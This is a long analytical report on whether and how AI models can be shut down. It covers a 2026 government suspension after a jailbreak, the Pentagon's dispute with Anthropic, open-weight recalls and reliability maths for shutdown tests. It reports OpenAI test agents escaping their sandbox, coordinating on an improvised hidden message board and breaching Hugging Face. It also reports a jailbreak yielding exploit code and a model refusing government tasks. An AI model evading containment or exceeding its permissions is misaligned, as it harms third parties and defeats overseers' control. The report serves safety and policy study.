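A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing several news accounts, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned senior officials about Fable 5. Officials also worried about cyberattacks and unauthorised access from China.

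David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, relays a somewhat different account that an official gave Axios. According to the official, the administration had pressed Anthropic to pause the release, and the models had to stay restricted, perhaps for several weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

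Anthropic's June 12 statement described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had so far received only verbal evidence from the government. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

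Anthropic conceded a little more in its June 30 account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

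That comparison is the most specific evidence either side has offered. But Anthropic produced it when it badly wanted its product back online, and an outsider would need Amazon's report to repeat it. If the comparison is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 was switched off, and no real danger required the June 12 shutdown. Sacks's account would instead mean that the danger was real and the shutdown came late.

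On either account, the 4 hours and 38 minutes cover only the end of the process. To use the fuel tank's terms, Amazon's researchers were the sensor, the Commerce Department was the logic solver, and Anthropic and the hosts (including Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic) were the final elements. A full response time would start when the researchers found the jailbreak and include any period in which officials asked for a pause and Anthropic declined. Anthropic cooperated quickly after a legal order, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a developer would act on a request it disagreed with.

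The tank also had a trip point, 19.92 metres, that everyone had agreed beforehand. There was no equivalent for jailbreaks. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

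For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak already having devastating effects on power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal doesn't commit the company to a shutdown at any score.

### The legal basis

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department had not published its legal reasoning when Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed the order three days later in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He thought the department was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations.

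These rules cover information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls the Fable 5 case the first time the government has enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

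He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but how well it fits depends on what exactly the government was controlling:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the server when people use a model through an API, so a control on them would not reach ordinary users. It would reach Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem.
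- **Dangerous outputs.** The rules cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answers could arguably count as such information. A ban on all foreign access would then need the further claim that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to stop those answers, which is what the two sides disagreed about.
- **Any use of the running model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order and has the weakest support. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

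Rozenshtein's point about the weights depends on them staying on Anthropic's servers. Bedrock runs the model on AWS's machines, and putting a copy on machines abroad would look much more like an ordinary export.

The procedure was also minimal. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The AI Kill Switch Act did not yet exist. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process. Anthropic objected to the order, but it also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

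### Switching the models back on

Under IEC 61511, engineers must specify how a system resets and restarts as well as how it stops. By Anthropic's account, the letter did not describe the security concern in any detail, so it can hardly have specified what fix would be enough. The two versions from the government's side also implied different conditions for restarting the model. Sacks's complaint called for a fix to one jailbreak, while the official quoted by Axios wanted the government's own systems hardened first.

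Anthropic repaired the safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) describes the outcome as "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's figures, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work than the old one did. At a 99% block rate, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it's unclear how much the suspension improved safety.

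Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on July 1 and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows an engineer using it on AWS's Bedrock the same day. It was also back in Copilot that day.

Not all products switched back to Fable 5 automatically. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 until someone opened each agent's settings and chose Fable 5 again.

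## Which copies of a model can its developer not switch off?

No host is known to have resisted when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But other Claude models were running in classified networks of the US Department of Defense, where Anthropic had no means of stopping them. A court case about those networks has produced the most detailed public evidence on what a developer can do to a copy inside a customer's system.

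### Claude in classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses. Anthropic trained a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for these agencies and supplied it through other companies' platforms.

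The contract terms prohibited use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused in February 2026. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws that let him exclude suppliers whose products might be sabotaged or manipulated.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael that gave the reasons for the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply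 Label* (2026), Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government does not dispute this.

In a court declaration in March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote that the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" (quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026). He said its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to disable a model, and could not see what military users typed. He also said an update would need approval from the government and the cloud provider.

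In April, Anthropic made the same case to the federal appeals court in Washington. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that a deployed model does not change on its own and that Anthropic cannot push changes the Pentagon has not approved. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, after the Pentagon and the cloud companies have tested it. Anthropic therefore has no influence over a model after delivery, unless the Pentagon invites Anthropic engineers with security clearances to work on it under Pentagon supervision.

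Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in it being true, but the government runs the networks and was well placed to contradict it. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted the evidence, and noted that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for these networks, but it does not cover Claude on an ordinary cloud service, where Anthropic had stopped Fable 5 two months earlier.

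Only the customer could remove Claude from these networks. In early March, Pentagon officials who had just called the model a national-security risk ordered staff to remove it, but allowed them to keep using it for up to 180 days. That period included time to find replacements, so it is a poor guide to how fast the Pentagon could act in an emergency. Civilian agencies moved faster after President Trump told them on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

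If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in one of these copies, it could warn the Pentagon and the contractor and offer a corrected version, but someone else would have to decide whether to stop using the old one.

### How the case stands

Hegseth used two laws, which led to two cases. On August 27, Lin set aside the designation under the older law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the designation under the 2018 law on May 19. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

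On September 25 the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had a remote switch. The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

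That second worry concerns refusals, which Anthropic trains into a model before delivery. According to the court opinion described in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users gave it. One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal can interrupt an operation just as a shutdown can, but it doesn't let the developer stop a copy after delivery because of something the developer has since learned.

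On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

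### One switch, two views of it

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to suspend their models, but the Pentagon excluded a developer partly because it feared that ability. The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law makes this conflict worse. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade group CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither word, read this way, requires a bad motive.

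A developer with a working remote switch inside a Pentagon network would fit those definitions better than Anthropic did. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. The 2018 law permits exclusion but does not require it. Congress could write an exception for switches that another law demands. Without that exception, a developer might have to choose between breaking the shutdown law and losing the customer.

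Customers have reasonable grounds to object to a developer keeping a remote switch. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. A hospital or an electricity company could make a similar argument. An intruder could use a remote switch, or a tired engineer could trigger it by mistake, and the June order showed that a government can force a developer to use it at a few hours' notice.

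One option is to give the customer the off switch and the developer a duty to warn, much as the Buncefield investigators wanted the site receiving the fuel to have ultimate control. This should work when the hazard is a fault in the model, since both companies want it fixed, but it won't work when the customer is causing the hazard on purpose. The two uses Anthropic prohibited were of that kind, and it could neither detect nor stop them in a classified network.

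### Open weights after a recall

Anthropic can at least contact someone about shutting down Claude Gov, whereas a developer that publishes its model's weights usually has no complete list of the people who hold them.

Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later. They said they had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which was required before release. By then other people had downloaded the files, and they soon uploaded copies to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The forwarding service OpenRouter later offered the model to customers. The case shows that one day of publication is enough to put a model beyond its developer's control. It isn't evidence of what a determined recall would achieve, because nobody has linked the model to serious harm and Microsoft made no visible effort to track down the copies.

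A developer in that position still has a few things it can do:

- **Stop updates.** The old files keep working exactly as before. Users may drift away over the following months as better models appear.
- **Notify users.** A warning reaches people who follow the developer or had to register for the download. It may persuade a company with a legal department, and it will also tell attackers which model to look for.
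- **Ask sites to remove the files.** This makes the model harder to find for people who would have downloaded it casually. It does nothing about copies already on disks, or about file-sharing networks with no central operator.
- **Sue.** Success depends on the licence. Microsoft had used Apache 2.0, which is expressly irrevocable, so people who kept WizardLM-2 were within their rights. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to delete them if Meta ends the agreement, but Meta can do that only when the user has broken the terms. Discovering that the model is dangerous is not a breach by the user.

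Very large models are somewhat easier for a regulator to restrict. The weights of the full DeepSeek-R1 take up nearly 700 gigabytes, far more than a laptop can run, so most people use it through a hosting company. Ordering the large hosts to stop offering it could end much of its ordinary use. Such an order would have the least effect on well-funded criminal groups and foreign governments, which can rent or buy their own machines.

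### Derivatives, stolen weights and devices

Fine-tuning adds to the number of copies of an open model that its developer cannot switch off. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. Hosting sites can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. To find derivatives, they have to rely largely on labels that uploaders fill in themselves. The original developer can publish a list of affected versions and ask the makers of derivatives to act, but it has no technical means of forcing them to. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would not have required the developer to shut down copies it did not control.

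Further training can remove the original model's fault, so a derivative may not need to be shut down. But the fault can also remain in a derivative that has a new name. Someone has to test each derivative to find out, and nobody will do that for 100,000 models.

The developer has a better legal position when weights are stolen, because the holder never had a licence. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta's takedown notices removed some links, but the files continued to circulate. In January 2024 a model known as Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Embedding a model on customers' own machines creates more places from which its weights can leak.

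Both leaks were public, so the developers knew about them. A spy agency that stole weights would keep the theft secret and ignore any court order. A developer that discovered the theft could close the security hole, tell the authorities, and warn other companies what the thief can now do, but none of this would stop the stolen copy. Developers therefore need to prevent theft in the first place, which takes a lot of work. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. Requiring a model to have regularly renewed permission to run might make a stolen copy less useful, if the thief could not remove the check.

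Copies on devices are easier to switch off, as long as the devices connect to the internet and the developer controls the software around the model. Google could remove Gemini Nano through a Chrome update, for example, but it could not remove a model file that the user has copied into another program.

Samsung's handling of the Galaxy Note 7 is a precedent for a forced recall. After some of the phones caught fire in 2016, Samsung recalled them all, and in December it announced an update that would stop the remaining US phones from charging. By then, owners had returned about 93% of the US phones. Verizon, a mobile network, at first refused to deliver the update because some customers would have had no other phone over the holidays, but it did so in January. Samsung needed months to reach the last few per cent, even though the danger was visible, it knew which networks to contact and most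 owners cooperated.

### Is it good that nobody can recall them?

Some people want models that nobody can switch off, and the events of 2026 have strengthened their case. A company that had built its product on downloaded weights lost nothing on June 12. Its supplier's bankruptcy, a price change or an order from a foreign government would not stop the model either. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic is close to an argument for open weights, because the Pentagon also wanted a model that no supplier could take away in the middle of a job.

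Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. By that test, recalling most open models would achieve little, because people could get the same help elsewhere.

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put more weight on irreversibility. A developer that releases a model's weights and then discovers a dangerous ability cannot undo the release. They think the risks of releasing some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits. Marginal risk is also hard to measure at release, because nobody yet knows everything the model can do.

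Much of this disagreement is about whether testing before release finds the important problems. Fable 5 is a discouraging example, since Amazon's researchers got past its heavily tested safeguards within days of its launch. Anthropic could at least put a new classifier in front of every copy. The developer of an open model could have published the same classifier, but anyone who wanted the old behaviour would not have installed it.

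The harm from a mistaken release also lasts longer than the harm from a mistaken shutdown. The government's order kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks, and if the order was a mistake, lifting it ended most of the damage. A developer cannot take back weights it has published. That favours caution about publishing the weights of a model with new and dangerous abilities. It is a weak reason for restricting a model that only matches what people can already download, and for such a model the protection that publishing gives against arbitrary shutdown seems worth having.

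### What would keep running

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

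Judging by general benchmarks, if every closed model stopped today, people could still run open models about as good as the best closed ones of early September. In cybersecurity, those open models would roughly match the closed models of last spring. Benchmarks may overstate how good open models are, and a three-month gap in scores could mean a larger gap in real work. Even so, much of the ability that worried the regulator could remain available when the stopped share for one company's model is 100%.

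How much this matters depends on the reason for the shutdown. If one version of a model follows instructions planted in invoices, stopping that version removes the fault, even though Kimi is still running. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, stopping it gives defenders time to repair vulnerable software before an open model can attack it. Given the gap that Epoch AI measured, an open model with Fable 5's cyber abilities would arrive in December 2026 or January 2027, six or seven months after Fable 5's release.

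## How often would a shutdown fail when needed, and how could tests show it?

A shutdown may fail when needed even if the developer or host can reach every copy of the model. The chance of failure depends on how often hidden faults arise, how long they go undetected, and how many people and machines the shutdown relies on.

### Hidden faults and the time between tests

A seized valve can go unnoticed for years, so engineers run proof tests, in which they trigger the shutdown and repair any faults they find.

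Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and a perfect test takes place every T years. Right after a test, the chance that the valve is broken is zero. After a time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore rises in a straight line to λT, drops to zero at the next test and starts rising again, like the teeth of a saw. If a demand can come at any moment, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average height of that line, which is half its peak:

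average PFD ≈ λT/2

*Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) explains the formula another way. On average, a fault appears halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2.

If a valve has a λ of 0.02 a year, or one hidden fault every 50 years, yearly tests give a PFD of 0.01 and quarterly tests give 0.0025. The whole improvement comes from finding faults sooner. In an example from Green and Bell, a shutdown with yearly tests has a PFD of 0.007, which is SIL 2. Testing it every other year doubles the PFD to 0.014, which is only SIL 1, so a cut in the maintenance budget can lower the SIL even if the equipment doesn't change.

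The result is only as accurate as the value used for λ. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) warns that failure rates for similar components often vary by up to a factor of three either way, depending on operating conditions. The yearly-test figure of 0.01 could therefore be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.03.

The same calculation works for a shutdown script, which breaks when something around it changes. Suppose a host makes one relevant change a month, and one change in 50 silently breaks the shutdown. That is 0.24 hidden faults a year, twelve times the valve's rate. The shutdown would be broken more than a tenth of the time with yearly tests, and about 1% of the time with monthly tests. Testing right after each change would be better than either schedule, since that is when the faults occur.

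### Faults that the tests miss

All of this assumes perfect tests. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen say this means that the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden fault and causes no new ones, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but sometimes close enough to reality.

Coverage, C, is the share of hidden faults that a test can reveal. The other faults stay until somebody overhauls or replaces the whole system, every L years:

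average PFD ≈ C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λL/2

The table uses the same λ of 0.02 a year, with an overhaul every ten years.

| Test interval | PFD at 100% coverage | PFD at 90% coverage | PFD at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| Three months | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| One month | 0.0008 | 0.011 | 0.050 |

If a test detects 90% of faults, no test schedule can bring the probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.01, because the faults the test misses alone contribute that much. A company in that position should improve the test before running it more often.

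HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists several reasons for gaps in test coverage. Some parts, such as canisters that release powder to suppress an explosion, can't survive a test. Engineers can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing workers to another hazard. AI developers face a similar difficulty, because a full shutdown test on a popular model would cause the same disruption as a spurious trip.

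Some faults will also escape any amount of testing. For example, if a cloud company's shutdown script omits one region, and the test checks only the regions on the script's list, the test will pass every time. Lundteigen (2007) describes a Norwegian method that adds a separate probability for such faults.

### The switch at Buncefield

The tank that overflowed at Buncefield in 2005 had an automatic shutdown, which contractors tested periodically. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate such sites as the "Competent Authority", investigated what went wrong, and this account follows their report, *Buncefield*.

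Tank 912 had two devices for measuring its level. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and could set off three alarms. An independent high-level switch, set above those alarms, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

The switch had a test lever. Raising it set off the alarm circuit, as rising fuel would. Testers then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch stopped working if the lever dropped any lower. The lower position was useful only on tanks where the switch detected a low level. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made any of this clear. The installer, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and did not fit one. After tests, the lever stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

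At 3:05 a.m. on December 11, the gauge stuck. The screen showed a steady level while petrol kept flowing in, so none of the three alarms sounded. The switch also did nothing. Petrol began spilling from the roof at 5:37. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed the vapour and told staff, and someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started a water pump, which probably made the spark that ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

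The formula λT/2 assumes that the chance of failure is zero right after each test. At Buncefield, however, a test could leave the switch unable to work. Testing more often would not have helped, and would have added more passes to the records. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that maintenance tests found the switch working while operating staff said it was not.

A test therefore needs to end with somebody confirming that the shutdown is ready for use again. Green and Bell want testers to record the equipment's condition before and after the test. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping. The same mistake could happen with an AI model. For example, an engineer could limit the shutdown tool to a list of test accounts for a drill, and nobody might remove the limit after the drill goes well.

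Almost any test would have found another fault. The control-room screen showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell never tested the button. Staff who wanted to stop the pipeline filling Tank 912 had to phone another terminal or activate a manual call point on the neighbouring site. A developer that has to ask a cloud company to stop a model is in much the same position.

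The site also had long periods when people knew a switch was out of action. The previous switch on Tank 912 had failed by the first week of April 2004, and the tank stayed in use until a new one arrived on July 1. Another busy petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a switch. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* counts such known downtime separately from hidden faults, and the downtime can easily contribute more. Nine months without a switch in ten years adds 0.075 to the chance of having no protection, over seven times the 0.01 from hidden faults in the yearly-test example.

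The gauge had stuck 14 times in about three months before the explosion. Supervisors often freed it by raising it and letting it settle again. They did not record the failures in the defects log, so the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. Anyone calculating how often the tank might need its switch would have started from far too low a number.

### Detection, decision and action

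A shutdown can also fail while the switch is in perfect order, because nobody notices the danger or nobody decides to act. Suppose, with purely hypothetical numbers, that:

- monitoring misses the dangerous condition 1 time in 10
- when monitoring catches it, the people in charge wrongly leave the model running 1 time in 20
- when they do order a stop, the technical stop fails 1 time in 100

The shutdown works only if all three steps do:

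PFD = 1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

If engineers make the technical stop ten times more reliable, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) falls only from 0.154 to 0.146. Even a perfect stop would leave it at 0.145. Halving the share of dangers that monitoring misses would instead lower it to 0.107. This is awkward for lawmakers because the technical stop is the easiest part to require and demonstrate.

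This sum works even if the three steps aren't independent, as long as each number is the chance that a step fails after the earlier ones have succeeded. But that condition makes it hard to reuse numbers measured elsewhere. For example, staff who respond well to an obvious alarm may respond badly to the ambiguous alerts that a more sensitive monitor would send.

The first two numbers may be too optimistic, because the fuel-storage guidance assumes at least 1 failure in 10 for an operator's whole response to an alarm. On detection, Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring never caught half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in ten trials.

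### OpenAI's thirty minutes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Each step of a shutdown went wrong at a different time during the incident.

A shutdown can fail because staff decide not to use it, even after monitoring detects a problem. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory, a store of software packages they were allowed to use. The leaders who later handled the incident did not learn how significant this was. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

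On July 5, OpenAI took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials after the agents' activity had crashed it. Evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, so the system had not stayed in a safe state. OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

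OpenAI has since changed its rule for such alerts. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), OpenAI says it expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The technical report adds a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and describes work on a system that would end an evaluation if the people paged did not respond.

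Members of Congress led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had questioned OpenAI about the incident. In a reply dated August 31, OpenAI referred them to the August 26 post. Casar (2026) noted this in a follow-up letter and called the answer insufficient. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told them about its work on automated shutdown but did not provide the logs they had asked for.

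Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let the evaluation continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. They had already traced the alert to real activity, so they could hardly have called it false. The rule should therefore make a wrong decision less likely, if the monitor classes the alert as severe. It will also cause more unnecessary pauses. These would disrupt an internal experiment only slightly, since it can start again the next day, but would be much more disruptive for a product with a million users.

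Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the process safety time, which depends on when the danger began. OpenAI's published timeline is consistent with several starting points.

| From | To | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access | They run code in a workload belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company | 32 hours |
| Agents regain internet access | Hugging Face's servers first disclose internal data to them | 77 hours |
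| Agents find working Hugging Face user credentials | Same disclosure | 19 hours |
| Agents craft the file that exploits Hugging Face's servers | Same disclosure | 86 minutes |
| Same disclosure | Agents share the stolen credentials with one another | 26 minutes |

If OpenAI used the full half hour to notify staff and the staff used their full half hour to check the alert, an hour would pass before anyone began to stop the agents. That delay fits easily into 19 hours and barely into 86 minutes, but it's too long for the last step in the table.

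The rule therefore relies on an early alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this sort of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch something new.

Pausing the agents would not have undone everything either. On July 9 they obtained Artifactory access tokens valid for a year, and someone would still have had to revoke them. OpenAI is still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the whole company, which suggests that in July the technical stop was not ready for a large emergency.

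OpenAI's end goal for severe issues is a fully autonomous shutdown, which would remove both the half hour of checking and the person who might recognise a false alarm.

### Two thousand deployments

A deployer mainly needs its own copy of a model to stop, but a regulator cares about every copy. Suppose a model runs in 2,000 deployments and each has a 0.01 chance of not stopping, independently of the others. On average, 20 will keep running. The chance that all of them stop is 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion.

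A developer could therefore almost never comply with a law that required it to stop every copy, even though each deployment is fairly reliable. For a 99% chance of stopping all 2,000, each could fail only about once in 200,000 demands, which is stricter than even SIL 4.

A workable requirement would state what share of deployments must stop, how reliably the shutdown must reach that share, and by when. With these numbers, a developer could promise to stop at least 98% of deployments and would almost never break that promise, because it allows for 40 failures.

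The reliability figure is necessary because very different fleets can have the same average number of deployments still running. Suppose all 2,000 deployments depend on one login system, which fails once in 100 demands. The average is again 20, but all the deployments stop 99 times out of 100, and none stop the other time.

The harm that the last 20 deployments can do depends on the hazard. Stopping 98% of deployments of similar size will prevent about 98% of invoice fraud, but an attacker who wants help with a cyberweapon can look for a deployment that still works, and one may be enough. Size also matters, because 20 forgotten test installations are a smaller problem than one popular app. A regulator might therefore want to know the share of normal traffic that has stopped as well as the share of deployments.

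### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose a company wants to show that its PFD is below 0.01. If the PFD were exactly 0.01, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls just under 5% at 299 tests. So after about 300 tests without a failure, the company can claim a PFD below 0.01 with 95% confidence.

Dividing three by the target PFD gives the approximate number of failure-free tests needed, which is about 3,000 for a PFD below 0.001. If one test fails, the company needs 473 tests in total, rather than 299, to support the original claim of a PFD below 0.01. A year of monthly drills without a failure is still compatible with a PFD of 0.22. At that pace, 300 drills would take 25 years, and the model would be retired long before then.

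Good systems can also fail the test. A shutdown with a true PFD of 0.001, ten times better than the target, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. A regulator that treated every failed test as a violation would give companies a reason to run few tests and make them easy.

Engineers pool the records of many valves instead of testing each one 300 times. Green and Bell give the example of 750 devices that operate in the same conditions for ten years and have 14 dangerous failures in total. That is about 0.0019 failures per device per year, so with yearly tests the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be a little under 0.001. When there are fewer than ten failures, Green and Bell advise using a more careful statistical method than simple division.

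Deployers with the same shutdown mechanism could pool their records too. Or a regulator could choose 300 of the 2,000 deployments at random and have them stopped. If all 300 stopped, the regulator could be 95% confident that at least 99% of the fleet would have stopped. This would test the technical stop 300 times, but it would test the decision to order a shutdown only once, because the same staff would send all 300 deployments the same order on the same afternoon.

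A program that blocks and unblocks a test account every hour would complete 300 tests in under two weeks. These tests would be worth running because they would quickly reveal an expired password, but they would not support a PFD below 0.01 for the whole shutdown. The statistics are valid only if the tests vary in the ways that real demands do, including demands that come at night or during a cloud outage.

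### What could count as a test

The cheapest realistic test is a drill. Someone sends a fake alert at 3 a.m., and the staff on duty have to find a person at each company involved who has the authority to stop the model. This would reveal wrong phone numbers and contracts that nobody can find. By the same calculation as before, 59 surprise drills without a wrong decision, or just over a year of weekly drills, would support the 0.05 probability of a wrong decision used above.

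Drills usually end before the model stops. Staff who suspect a drill may order a shutdown more readily than they would in an emergency, when doing so would cut off paying customers. To test detection too, the organisers can plant simulated attacks for the monitoring to find, but they can only simulate attacks that somebody has already thought of.

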